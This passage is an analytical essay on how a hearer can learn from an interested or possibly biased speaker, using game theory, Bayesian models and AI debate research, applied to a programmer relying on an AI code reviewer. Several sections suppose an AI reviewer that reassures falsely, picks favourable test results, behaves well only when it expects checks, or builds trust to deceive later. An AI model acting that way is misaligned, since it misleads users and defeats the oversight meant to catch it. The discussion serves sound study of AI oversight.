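The assurance view also demands a lot of both parties, because each must recognise the other's intentions about their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites developmental research suggesting that children usually can't do this until they are five or six, and some autistic people much later or not at all. Yet both groups surely learn from their parents' testimony.

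Faulkner defends a version of the assurance view, but concedes in *Précis of "Knowledge on Trust"* (2012) that it seems to fit only face-to-face exchanges shaped by trust. He responds with a story about how testimony could have arisen, in which people had to trust each other before there were regularities for anyone to predict. Faulkner (2021) argues that an assurance gives a hearer a reason only with the help of a presumption, which is part of trust, that the speaker is truthful and in a position to know. This brings the assurance view back to the problem of cooperation, because a hearer facing an interested source still needs to find out whether the speaker is truthful.

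### What the speaker must be like

Affective trust, Pettit's mechanism and assurance all require the speaker to know that someone is relying on him, because he can't respond to a need he hasn't noticed. But this knowledge helps the hearer only if the speaker also has the right motives, since a confidence trickster also knows that his victim relies on him. Signs that a programmer is about to release her code could lead an AI system to check more carefully or to reassure her more warmly. Whether the system could also be answerable for its report, as the assurance view requires, depends partly on whether its outputs are testimony.

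An internalised norm of truthfulness is more useful to the programmer because it works even when nobody would discover a false report. A system might have something that plays the same role, without guilt or shame, if its training consistently favoured true reports. If its training favoured reports that people believed, whether or not they were true, the system would be more like a speaker who avoids only the errors that others will notice.

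Sanctions, resentment and the wish for a good reputation can keep a speaker honest only if he has something to lose and someone can discover a falsehood and trace it to him. Tracing is difficult with security flaws that come to light years later. A user's resentment may do an AI system no harm. The company that built it can lose customers or face a lawsuit, but this improves the system's reports only if the company learns of the errors and changes the system. The threat of losing customers can also make the reports less accurate, if customers dislike a reviewer that keeps delaying their releases.

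Hinchman's bank teller case resembles the programmer's more closely than any conversation between friends does. A customer relies on a teller to transfer money and thinks the teller ought to do it, but they have no personal relationship. Hinchman argued that this fits Faulkner's definition of affective trust, so the definition is too broad. Faulkner replied that the teller responds to the demands of account holders generally, not to this customer's dependence, so the customer has predictive trust together with a belief about what tellers ought to do. The programmer is likewise one user among many, and she could reasonably have at most this kind of trust. It would need to rest on evidence that something keeps the system to its task, as supervision and audits do for the teller.

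## What can be learned from a speaker whose motive is known

Economists have asked how much a hearer can learn from a speaker when nothing keeps him truthful except his own interests. They assume a strategic speaker, who chooses what to say by its expected effect on the hearer. They usually also assume that the hearer knows what the speaker wants, which makes her task much easier than if his preferences were hidden. How much she can learn depends on whether he can lie freely, whether she can check what he shows her, and whether anyone is arguing against him.

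### Cheap talk

Cheap talk consists of statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the hearer cannot check. Crawford and Sobel (1982) gave the standard analysis in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, a speaker knows some fact, a hearer acts on what he tells her, and her action affects them both. The hearer knows the speaker's motive and allows for it. In equilibrium, his choice of words is best for him given how she responds, and her response is best for her given when he uses those words.

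Jiang (2025), in the course notes *Module 4*, gives the example of a regional manager who reports to his chief executive. A project's quality is a number *m*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The executive wants to invest an amount *y* equal to *m*, and the manager wants her to invest *m* + *b*, where *b* is his bias. Her loss is (*y* − *m*)² and his is (*y* − *m* − *b*)². Let *b* be 1/20, so he always wants slightly more investment than she does.

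He can't simply report the number. If she took his reports at face value, a manager whose project was worth 0.50 would report 0.55 and get the investment he wanted. If she subtracted 0.05 from every report, he would add 0.10. Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992), in *Strategic information transmission*, confirm that whenever *b* is above zero, no equilibrium reveals the exact number.

Vague messages work better. Suppose he can say only that a project is poor, middling or good. He can no longer exaggerate by 0.05, because the smallest available exaggeration moves her investment a long way, usually past the amount he wants. Most managers then prefer the accurate word. Only a manager whose project lies exactly on the boundary between two words is indifferent between them, and this fixes where the boundaries fall:

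1. When she hears that the quality lies between two boundaries, she invests the midpoint, which is her best guess.
2. A manager at boundary *a*ᵢ wants an investment of *a*ᵢ + *b*. He is indifferent if this is equally far from the midpoints of the intervals on either side.
3. Working this out gives *a*ᵢ₊₁ − *a*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*, so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*, here 1/5.
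4. If there are three intervals and the lowest has length *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 1/5) + (*x* + 2/5) = 1, so *x* = 2/15. The boundaries are 2/15 and 7/15.
5. Four intervals would need a total length of more than 1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5 = 6/5, which doesn't fit between 0 and 1. Three messages are therefore the most he can use.

| Message | Quality of the project | Her investment |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 to 2/15 | 1/15 |
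| Middling | 2/15 to 7/15 | 3/10 |
| Good | 7/15 to 1 | 11/15 |

The listener learns more when the speaker calls a project "poor", which goes against his bias, than when he calls it "good". "Poor" narrows the quality down to a small range, while "good" covers more than half of all projects.

As the bias grows, the manager can credibly send fewer distinct messages. With two intervals, the upper one must be longer by 4*b*, which is possible only if *b* is below 1/4. At 1/4 or above, the manager conveys nothing. The manager of the worst project then wants an investment of at least 1/4. If he admits how bad the project is, she invests nothing, which is at least 1/4 too little. If she learns nothing from him, she invests 1/2, which is at most 1/4 too much. He therefore has no reason to admit that the project is bad, and neither does anyone with a better one. She learns nothing from a favourable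 report because every manager would give the same one.

The manager loses from this too. Her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, with no information and about 0.016 with three messages. His is hers plus *b*² in both cases, so he would gain if he could get her to believe him. There are also equilibria with fewer messages than the maximum. In one of these, which exists however small the bias, she ignores him, so he has no reason to say anything meaningful. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the speaker learns the fact, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most messages. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that these equilibria exist, but they repaired the proof and the theorem stands.

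In the code review case, the system might dislike security flaws as much as the programmer does but care more than she does about releasing on time. Suppose a flaw's severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that she gains 0.3 from releasing the code but loses an amount equal to the severity. The system acts as though the gain were 0.5, so it reports "no flaw worth stopping for" whenever the severity is below 0.5. The average severity in those cases is 0.25, which is less than her gain, so she does better on average to release, although she would have stopped for a flaw between 0.3 and 0.5 had she known its severity. If the system acted as though the gain were 0.7, the average would be 0.35, and she would hold the code back whatever the system reported.

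A speaker who wants the hearer to choose the same one of two actions regardless of the facts is worse still, because every equilibrium is then uninformative (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4*). If a system gained whenever she released the code, sound or not, its all-clear would give her no evidence that the code was sound.

Even this speaker can be informative when comparing options. Wolitzky gives an example from the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer wants at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so he has no reason to lie about which is better. Naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also benefits the buyer. The programmer might similarly learn from a system eager for a release which of two versions of her change is safer. But a seller who earned slightly more from one good would have a reason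 to name it every time, and Wolitzky doubts that equilibria like this one survive such small preferences.

### Speakers who can conceal but not lie

Some speakers can't lie because the hearer can check whatever they show her. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom imagines a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He may conceal any of them or be vague about them, but he can't misreport them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him or because the law forbids false advertising. Sanford Grossman analyzed essentially the same situation at about the same time, in work on warranties.

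Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worth £1,000, £2,000 or £3,000, and every seller has an inspection certificate stating his car's value, which he can show or withhold.

1. If no seller showed a certificate, buyers would pay the average, £2,000. A seller with a £3,000 car would do better to show his.
2. Buyers would then know that a silent seller has a car worth £1,000 or £2,000, and would pay £1,500. A seller with a £2,000 car would now do better to show his certificate too.
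3. Only sellers with £1,000 cars would still be silent, so buyers would pay a silent seller £1,000. He gains nothing from concealment, because buyers already assume the worst.

Milgrom proves that in every reasonable equilibrium of his game the salesman reveals everything relevant to the buyer's decision, through a process economists call unravelling. He describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism". Knowing the salesman's motive helps her, because she can infer from his silence that the information he is withholding is unfavourable.

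The result depends on strong assumptions. Milgrom points out that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Suppose instead that half of the sellers never had an inspection, regardless of what their cars are worth. Silent sellers then include both those with no certificate, whose cars are worth £2,000 on average, and those hiding a certificate for a £1,000 car. The average silent seller's car is worth £1,750. Owners of £2,000 cars still show any certificates they have, but owners of £1,000 cars stay silent and are overpaid by £750.

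Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable items, as many as she can absorb, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has shown her. An AI system that ran forty tests and described five in its summary might have chosen the five most favourable. A programmer who read those five as typical would then be too optimistic, even if the summary described them accurately.

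Unravelling also fails completely when the speaker can lie. Sanchirico (2001), in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, illustrates this with a number between one and ten. The speaker knows it is three and wants the hearer to think it is as high as possible. If he must name a range that contains the true number, the hearer can announce that she will always assume the lowest number in the range. His best reply is then a range that starts at three, so she learns the truth. If he can lie, he says the number is ten.

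### Several interested speakers

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that when a hearer can verify speakers' information, he may not need speakers with competing interests to expose each other. If he is strategically sophisticated and knows enough about the subject and the speakers' preferences, he can learn the truth from one speaker by assuming the worst about whatever that speaker omits.

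To learn from what a speaker leaves out, a listener needs to know both what he could have mentioned and what he wants. A car buyer who has never heard of timing belts won't notice that the seller hasn't mentioned his. One who doesn't know what the seller wants can't tell which omissions are suspicious. A surveyor's failure to mention damp in a house is a bad sign if he is working for the owner, who wants a high price. It is a good sign if he is working for a rival bidder who wants to scare the buyer off, because he would have mentioned any damp he found.

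If the hearer lacks this knowledge or sophistication, competition does not generally make up for it. Two diesel car dealers may each tell a buyer what is wrong with the other's stock, but neither will tell her what is wrong with diesels. Competition does help if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one will want to reveal any fact that another wants to hide. The hearer may then need little or no prior knowledge, since the speakers will raise the relevant points themselves. Milgrom and Roberts find the same when the hearer is trying to advance the speakers' own welfare, as an arbitrator might. In other settings she needs both competition and a sceptical attitude.

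Several speakers can also help when she can't verify anything. Wolitzky describes a hearer who questions two speakers and, if their answers differ, does something that both dislike. Neither gains by being the only one to lie, so there is an equilibrium in which both tell the truth. A programmer could adopt this policy by dropping both review systems and hiring a specialist if their reports conflict. Wolitzky admits that the hearer may not have an available action that both speakers dislike. The policy also doesn't deter the speakers from telling the same lie, which two systems with similar training might do without coordinating.

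### Costs and penalties

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two main approaches in the theory of direct communication, one in which lying carries no penalty, as in cheap talk, and one in which it is impossible, as in Milgrom's sales encounter. Most real speakers fall between these cases, since they can lie but may be penalized for it.

A penalty deters a lie only if the speaker expects to lose more by lying than he gains. If a dealer makes an extra £500 by calling a bad car sound, and a false description would cost him £5,000 in court, he loses money on average if buyers catch him more than one time in ten. If they catch him one time in twenty, the lie costs him £250 on average, so he still profits. Even a large penalty may do little to deter a reviewer from lying about security flaws, because the flaws may surface too late for anyone to blame the reviewer.

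Sanchirico criticises scholars who justify the assumption that witnesses don't lie by mentioning that perjury is a crime. A court needs evidence to convict someone of perjury, so the question of whom to believe comes up again. He proposes that legal evidence is informative when it costs more to produce for someone whose claim is false. In his example, a regulator wants firms to comply with a rule that costs them $100,000 to follow. A firm that has complied can produce a certain presentation for $20,000, and one that hasn't can produce it only for $140,000. The regulator fines every firm that doesn't produce it $130,000. A firm that breaks the rule will pay the fine, because fabricating the presentation costs more. Complying and producing the presentation costs $120,000 in total, $10,000 less than the fine, so firms comply, and the presentation shows that they have.

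The same test applies to an AI system's report. A long, carefully worded review takes a careful human reviewer hours, and someone who hadn't read the code would find it hard to imitate. An AI system can produce one about as easily whether or not it has examined the code properly. Tests that the programmer can rerun herself are better evidence, because invented results would not reappear.

### Statements against interest

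Knowing a speaker's motive gives a hearer reason to discount statements that serve the motive, but it makes statements that go against it more convincing. Suppose half of a dealer's cars are faulty, and he calls 95 per cent of the sound cars and 80 per cent of the faulty ones sound. A buyer learns very little when he calls a car sound. But when he calls a car faulty, the probability that it is faulty rises from 50 to 80 per cent, because he says this of only 5 per cent of sound cars but 20 per cent of faulty ones.

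American courts apply this reasoning to hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts normally exclude hearsay, but Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception if the speaker can't testify and his statement was so contrary to his interest in money or property, or so likely to expose him to legal liability, that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. In a criminal case, if the statement would expose the speaker to criminal liability, the rule also requires other circumstances that support its trustworthiness.

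The Supreme Court limited the hearsay exception for statements against interest in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had caught a man driving a car with cocaine in the boot, and he told an investigator that he was carrying it for Williamson. The Court held that the exception covers only the remarks that incriminate the speaker, not everything else in the same confession, reasoning that mixing truth with falsehood is an effective way to lie. The driver's remarks about Williamson might also have served his own interests, since a suspect can hope for leniency if he names someone more important.

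Interested sources outside court also mix admissions with self-serving claims. A car dealer may point out a scratch on the door so that the buyer will believe him about the gearbox. If an AI system reports three untidy variable names and then says that the code has no security flaw, the admissions do it almost no harm and don't support the claim about security. A report of a serious flaw would be a statement against interest if the system's only incentive were to reassure. If its operator also sold security repairs, the same report would serve the operator's interest, so a programmer can use this test only if she knows whether the incentives favor reporting flaws or hiding them.

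### Arguments the hearer can check

A hearer can sometimes ignore the speaker's motives. If a notorious liar says that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97, she can multiply the two numbers. He may have told her which numbers to try, but her justification comes from the multiplication. If he said only that 8,051 is not prime, she would have just his word for it. An argument from an interested speaker is therefore useful to the extent that she can check its steps without relying on him.

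Many arguments combine claims the listener can check with claims she has to take on trust. Suppose a salesman argues that a car is sound because it has new brakes, a full service history and a careful former owner. His customer can check the first two claims but probably not the third. If a necessary step in the argument rests on his word, then so does her belief in the conclusion. He has also chosen what to include, so she still needs to ask, as in Milgrom's game, what he left out.

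The programmer or a colleague can test a reported flaw, but a report that the code is secure is a claim about everything an attacker might do. A system can sometimes support that claim with a formal proof, which a small, well-understood program can check step by step. The programmer then needs to trust the checking program and the written specification of what counts as secure, but not the system that found the proof. Such proofs are hard to produce, and they don't cover attacks that the specification leaves out.

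### AI debate

*AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes a way to get checkable arguments from systems that know more than their judge. Two AI systems give opposing answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system wins only if the other loses, so their interests are fully opposed, which meets Milgrom and Roberts's condition. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the programmer's case, one system would argue that her code has no flaw, and the other would try to find one. The second system would have to point to a particular line, and she might need to understand only that line to decide who was right.

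"AI Safety via Debate" (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses an analogy from the theory of computation to argue that a judge can learn more from two opposed speakers than from one. A judge with limited time who hears one speaker can confirm only claims that have a short proof, such as a factorisation. To prove that White can force a win in a long board game, a speaker would have to cover every reply that Black could make, which may take longer than the judge has. In a debate, Black's defender picks the reply he thinks best, White's defender answers it, and the judge has to follow only one line of play. If both sides play perfectly, which actual systems do not, a debate can settle a much larger class of questions than a single speaker can.

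In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Given six pixels, it identified 59.4 per cent of the digits without a debate. When two systems argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. The debaters could withhold pixels but not alter them, so they resembled speakers who can conceal evidence but can't lie.

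*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which two copies of a language model read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story but could see whether the debaters' quotations really came from it. Human judges answered correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent with no help. Weaker language models acting as judges answered correctly 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent with no help. The verified quotations matter for interpreting this result because they gave the judges evidence that neither debater could fake.

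Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. They compared it with consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when only the debaters had read the text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information and was less capable. The programmer can see the code but lacks the skill to assess it, so her case is closer to the one with mixed results.

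Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The judges assessed factual claims after hearing either two AI advisers on opposite sides or a single adviser. Debate improved their accuracy by about 10 per cent overall compared with the single adviser. It helped the mainstream judges more than the sceptics, though it moved sceptics who had started out wrong towards the truth.

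A debater can also exploit the judge's limits. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into so many plausible steps that his opponent knows one must be wrong but can't find it. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a protocol in which one system breaks a claim into parts and the other only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest system can succeed without much more computing power than its opponent. This result is theoretical, and it does not show how well AI systems would follow the protocol after training.

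Debate could give the programmer more reason to believe the all-clear, because a flaw is less likely if a challenger that wants to find one reports nothing. Suppose that one change in five contains a flaw and that the challenger finds 70 per cent of flaws. If it finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls from 20 to about 7 per cent. This assumes that the challenger was really trying. If both systems came from a developer whose training favoured reassurance, the challenger might overlook flaws that it could have found, and the probability would stay closer to 20 per cent.

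## What can be learned from a speaker whose motive is unknown

The hearers in these games know what the speaker wants, so they can discount his words accordingly. A hearer who doesn't know has to judge from the same report both whether the claim is true and what kind of speaker is making it. In Bayesian models of source reliability, she starts with a probability that the claim is true and a probability that the source is reliable, and revises both after each report.

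### Random sources and slanted ones

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann developed one of the best-known models of this kind. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, used it to study experimental results from doubtful instruments, and their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology* extends it to witnesses. In the basic model, a reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable one reports at random, as if it tossed a coin, whatever the facts are. The hearer doesn't know which kind she has, and she assumes that the source's reliability has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Let *p* be her probability for the claim, *r* her probability that the source is reliable, and *a* the chance that an unreliable source says yes. After a yes, the rule gives:

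probability of the claim = *p* × (*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)) ÷ (*p* × *r* + *a*(1 − *r*))

A coin toss is a fair model of a broken thermometer or a witness who guesses. A dealer who calls every car sound is no more informative than a coin, but he gives the same answer every time. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, lists the assumption that unreliable sources are random as a limitation of Bovens and Hartmann's model. Setting *a* to 1 makes the random source always say yes, which is the simplest kind of slant.

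Suppose the programmer thinks her code has a 0.7 chance of being safe and a new reviewer has a 0.5 chance of being reliable. The reviewer reports "safe" and gives the same answer the next two times she asks.

| If an unreliable reviewer | Code is safe, after one report | Code is safe, after three reports | Reviewer is reliable, after one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| tosses a coin | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
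| always reports "safe" | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

If a listener thinks a reviewer is either reliable or answering by coin flip, a report of "safe" raises her trust, because a reliable reviewer gives that report 70 per cent of the time and a coin flip gives it only half the time. If she thinks the reviewer is either reliable or slanted towards "safe", the same report lowers her trust. Asking the same question again helps her detect coin flipping, because the answers will soon contradict each other, but it doesn't help her detect a slanted reviewer, whose answers are as consistent as a reliable one's.

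Agreement between witnesses can mislead a hearer in a similar way. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in the chapter *Testimony*, discuss "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which an unlikely report may be more credible than a likely one when several independent witnesses agree on it. Suppose the two strangers giving directions to the station each have an even chance of knowing the way, and otherwise guess. If there are two possible streets and they name the same one, the probability that the station is there rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If there are ten streets, it rises from 0.1 to 0.93, since chance agreement is rarer. But if strangers who don't know the way always name the café owner's street, and both strangers name it, the probability that the station is on that one of the ten streets is only 0.31, a third of what a visitor would believe if she thought they were guessing.

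The philosopher Erik Olsson's model covers more kinds of source, from always right, through random, to always wrong. But a hearer who starts with mild trust and no opinion on the subject will mistake consistent lies for consistent truths, because she has only the reports to go on. In computer simulations, hearers who adjust their trust in this way are hardly more accurate than hearers whose trust never changes. The model also implies that a hearer who thinks a source is wrong more often than right should treat its "safe" as evidence of a flaw. This is correct for a systematic liar but not for a slanted reviewer, which also reports "safe" when the code is safe.

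### The code review case in numbers

Suppose that 70 per cent of changes like the programmer's are safe, and that there are two kinds of reviewer. An honest reviewer is competent and unbiased, and gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time whether the code is safe or flawed. An interested reviewer reports "safe" every time. If *h* is her probability that the reviewer is honest, the calculation runs:

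1. Safe code gets a report of "safe" with probability 0.95*h* + (1 − *h*).
2. Flawed code gets a report of "safe" with probability 0.05*h* + (1 − *h*).
3. Multiply the figure for safe code by 0.7 and the figure for flawed code by 0.3. The probability that the code is safe is the safe product divided by the sum of both.

If *h* is 0.5, safe code gets a report of "safe" with probability 0.975 and flawed code with probability 0.525. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of safe and flawed code, 0.7 and 0.3, gives 0.6825 and 0.1575, which sum to 0.84. The probability that code reported as "safe" is safe is therefore 0.6825 ÷ 0.84, or about 0.81.

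| Probability that the reviewer is honest | "Safe" if the code is safe | "Safe" if the code is flawed | Code is safe, given "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.955 | 0.145 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.525 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

A little doubt about the reviewer's motive greatly increases the programmer's risk of releasing a flaw. When she goes from certainty that the reviewer is honest to 90 per cent confidence, the risk nearly triples, from 2.2 to 6.1 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that the code is safe, she has to be about 93 per cent sure that the reviewer is honest. Greater competence would hardly make up for the doubt. Even if an honest reviewer never made mistakes, 10 per cent doubt about its honesty would leave a 4.1 per cent chance of a flaw.

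An interested reviewer's "safe" is evidence of neither safety nor a flaw, so suspicion about the reviewer's motive can't lower the probability of safety below 0.70, where it stood before the report.

The programmer doesn't know which way an incentive would push the reviewer, so she should also allow for the possibility that it reports a flaw every time. This doesn't change how she should treat a report of "safe", because an alarmist reviewer would never give one, but it can greatly weaken the evidence from a reported flaw. If the only possible bias is toward reassurance, a reported flaw cuts the probability that the code is safe from 0.70 to 0.11. If the reviewer is as likely to be alarmist as honest, the same report cuts the probability only to 0.56.

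### What a track record shows

The obvious way to learn about a reviewer is to check some of its work. Suppose a specialist checks ten of the reviewer's past reports and finds them all correct. An honest reviewer would get all ten right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. One that always reports "safe" would be right only when the code was safe, so it would get all ten right with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. If the programmer initially thought there was an even chance that the reviewer was honest, the programmer should now put that probability at 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.03), or about 0.95.

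This figure is right if the programmer learns only the score, but she can do better if she sees the reports themselves. If even one of the ten is a correct report of a flaw, the reviewer can't be one that always says "safe", and she can be certain that it is honest, provided she has ruled out a bias toward alarm. If all ten are correct reports of "safe", her probability that it is honest falls from 0.50 to 0.37, because a reviewer that always says "safe" is certain to be right about ten safe changes, while an honest one has a 60 per cent chance of being right about all of them. A perfect score on sound code is therefore slight evidence against the reviewer's honesty, so she needs a test that includes flawed code.

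Even a test that includes flawed code can help expose an interested reviewer only if the reviewer behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. Suppose it reviews code as well as an honest reviewer whenever a check is likely, and reports "safe" whenever a check is unlikely. It will then get all ten reports right with probability 0.60, the same as an honest reviewer, so the programmer should still think it equally likely to be honest or interested. A thousand correct reports would not change this. When the system then tells her that her own change is safe, the probability that it is safe is 0.81, the same as if she had never seen the record.

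Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the reviewer is honest, a 25 per cent chance that it always says "safe", and a 25 per cent chance that it slants only unchecked reports. Ten correct reports nearly rule out the possibility that it always says "safe", and the probability that the reviewer is honest rises to 0.66. More tests can never raise it above two-thirds, because they can't distinguish an honest reviewer from one that slants only unchecked reports.

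The usefulness of a record therefore depends on whether the source can tell when it is being checked, and some AI models notice when they are being tested. Unannounced checks on live work are more informative. Suppose three in ten live code changes are flawed, and a company has a specialist recheck one in ten live reviews, chosen at random after they are finished. A reviewer that always passes live code then has a 3 per cent chance of being caught on each review, and about a 95 per cent chance over a hundred reviews. This assumes that the specialist finds the flaws and that the reviewer cannot predict which reviews will be rechecked. A single user would still have to rely on the company's account of the results.

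### Earning belief in order to spend it

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) analyses a relationship in which one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. A person becomes credible by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information, so even someone with bad intentions may find it worthwhile to be reliable. Sobel also describes when it is in that person's interest to exploit the resulting reputation.

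A small game of this type shows how the stakes matter. In each of two rounds, a speaker reports whether a claim is true, the hearer assigns the claim a probability, and she then learns whether it was true. The two claims are unrelated, and each is as likely to be true as false. The speaker is equally likely to be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy. In each round the hearer loses the square of the difference between her probability and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An enemy gains whatever she loses.

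In equilibrium, an enemy sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth in the first round, and if he told the truth then, he lies in the second. If he always lied in the first round, a hearer who got a true report would be sure she had met a friend, so he would gain more by telling the truth and fooling her completely later. If he always told the truth in the first round, she would fully believe his first report, so he would gain by lying at once.

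| Importance of the second report | Enemy tells the truth in the first round | Probability that he is a friend, after one true report |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 32 per cent | 0.76 |
| Ten times the first | 75 per cent | 0.57 |

The hearer begins with a probability of 0.5 in both cases. The more the second report matters, the more an enemy gains by being truthful in the first, and the less she can learn from his truthfulness. Likewise, if the programmer thought the source might be waiting for something important, accurate reviews of minor changes would give her little assurance about a change to password handling.

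During the Second World War, German intelligence gained control of the Red Orchestra, a spy network that sent reports to Moscow by radio. The Germans kept the transmitters running and at first sent accurate and important information, presumably so that the Soviets would still trust the network when the Germans wanted to deceive them.

An AI system could produce the same record without such a plan. If graders penalised false reports only where they could detect them, training might result in a system that is accurate on easily checked matters and slanted on others. The programmer would see a run of true reports in either case.

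In the two-round game, a friend never makes mistakes, so one lie exposes the enemy. Real sources make mistakes even when they are honest. Benabou and Laroque, in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's model to speakers whose own information is imperfect, such as insiders and market gurus. They find that an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out, because the public can't be sure whether a wrong forecast was a lie or an honest error. Suppose that an honest reviewer is wrong in 5 per cent of its reports and a dishonest one in 10 per cent, because it adds one deliberate falsehood for every honest mistake. If the reviewer is initially as likely to be honest as dishonest, finding one error in ten checked reports lowers the probability that it is honest only to 0.45. A dishonest security reviewer has the further advantage that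 people expect reviewers to miss some flaws.

### Honest advisers who fear looking biased

Sobel's friend always tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, asks whether a friend who cared about being believed later would do so. In his example, a social scientist who is not racist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker she advises will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is mistaken.

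In Morris's model, an adviser gives someone advice on two decisions, and the decision-maker learns the right answer after each one. A good adviser has exactly the same goals as the decision-maker, while a bad one always wants the decision to lean the same way. Neither has perfect information. In the second round, neither has any reason left to protect a reputation, so the good adviser reports honestly and the bad one always recommends what she favours. The second round is like the code review case with a reviewer that is either honest or always says "safe".

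In the first round, the advice affects the adviser's reputation even when it turns out to be correct. One of Morris's illustrations is a financial adviser who may be trying to sell off surplus stock. Suppose the investor gives her an even chance of being honest, an honest adviser is right three times in four, and a dishonest one always says "buy". If she says "buy" and the investment does well, the probability that she is honest falls from 0.5 to 0.43. If it does badly, the probability falls to 0.2. If she says "don't buy", he can be certain that she is honest, whatever happens to the investment.

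An honest adviser who thinks the investment is good then has to choose between helping the investor now and being believed later. Morris proves that if later decisions matter enough, the first round of advice conveys no information. As honest advisers say "don't buy" more often to protect their reputations, the investor learns less from hearing it, so a false "don't buy" does him less harm and honest advisers have less reason to avoid it. Saying "buy" hurts an adviser's reputation more and more, until even a dishonest adviser has nothing to gain from saying it.

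Keeping track of advisers' reputations affects the investor in three ways. A bad adviser may moderate her advice to protect her name, and the investor may learn which kind of adviser he has, both of which help him. But a good adviser may also distort her advice, and Morris finds that any of the three effects can be the largest. A programmer who drops every reviewer that seems too reassuring could therefore drive honest reviewers to report flaws that aren't there.

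The result depends on the hearer knowing which bias to suspect. If he thinks a bad adviser is equally likely to lean either way, there is an equilibrium in which good advisers tell the truth, because neither answer looks more suspicious. Morris warns that this holds only when there are two possible answers. With more, advisers would tend to choose answers near the middle. So the programmer may benefit a little from not knowing the direction of any bias, provided she asks for a verdict of "safe" or "flawed". If she asks for a severity score, an honest reviewer protecting its reputation might avoid both ends of the scale.

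Distortion is also less likely if good advisers value telling the truth for its own sake. If an adviser can prove afterwards what she knew, concern for her reputation can keep her truthful. Morris's argument therefore applies best to expert judgements that nobody can fully document, and less well to a review that lists its tests in a form the programmer can repeat.

### When the hearer can't put a probability on the motive

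All of these calculations require the probability that the source is honest. The programmer has no idea what it is, and if she made up a number, the result would look more precise than it is.

One old answer is to treat the possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours any of them. If she counts two possibilities, honest and interested, each gets a probability of 0.5, and the code is safe with probability 0.81. But she could instead count five, one for no incentive and one each for an incentive from the developer, the operator, the training and the system's own goals. Honesty then gets one-fifth, and the probability that the code is safe drops to 0.74. She is equally ignorant in both cases and has no reason to prefer one count to the other.

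Even where a probability of 0.5 seems natural, it can mean different things. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with fifty red and fifty black balls and one with a hundred red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the urn whose contents they know, although they have no reason to prefer red or black in the other. An even chance seems to deserve more confidence when it is based on knowledge than when it is based on ignorance, but both are written as the same number.

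Some philosophers and statisticians therefore let a person hold a set of probabilities, called imprecise probabilities, and apply Bayes' rule to each one. If the programmer will say only that the chance of honesty is between 0.2 and 0.9, then after a report of "safe" her probability that the code is safe runs from 0.74 to 0.94. If she won't rule out any chance of honesty, it runs from 0.70 to 0.98. These ranges accurately describe what she has learned from the report and leave open what she can't settle.

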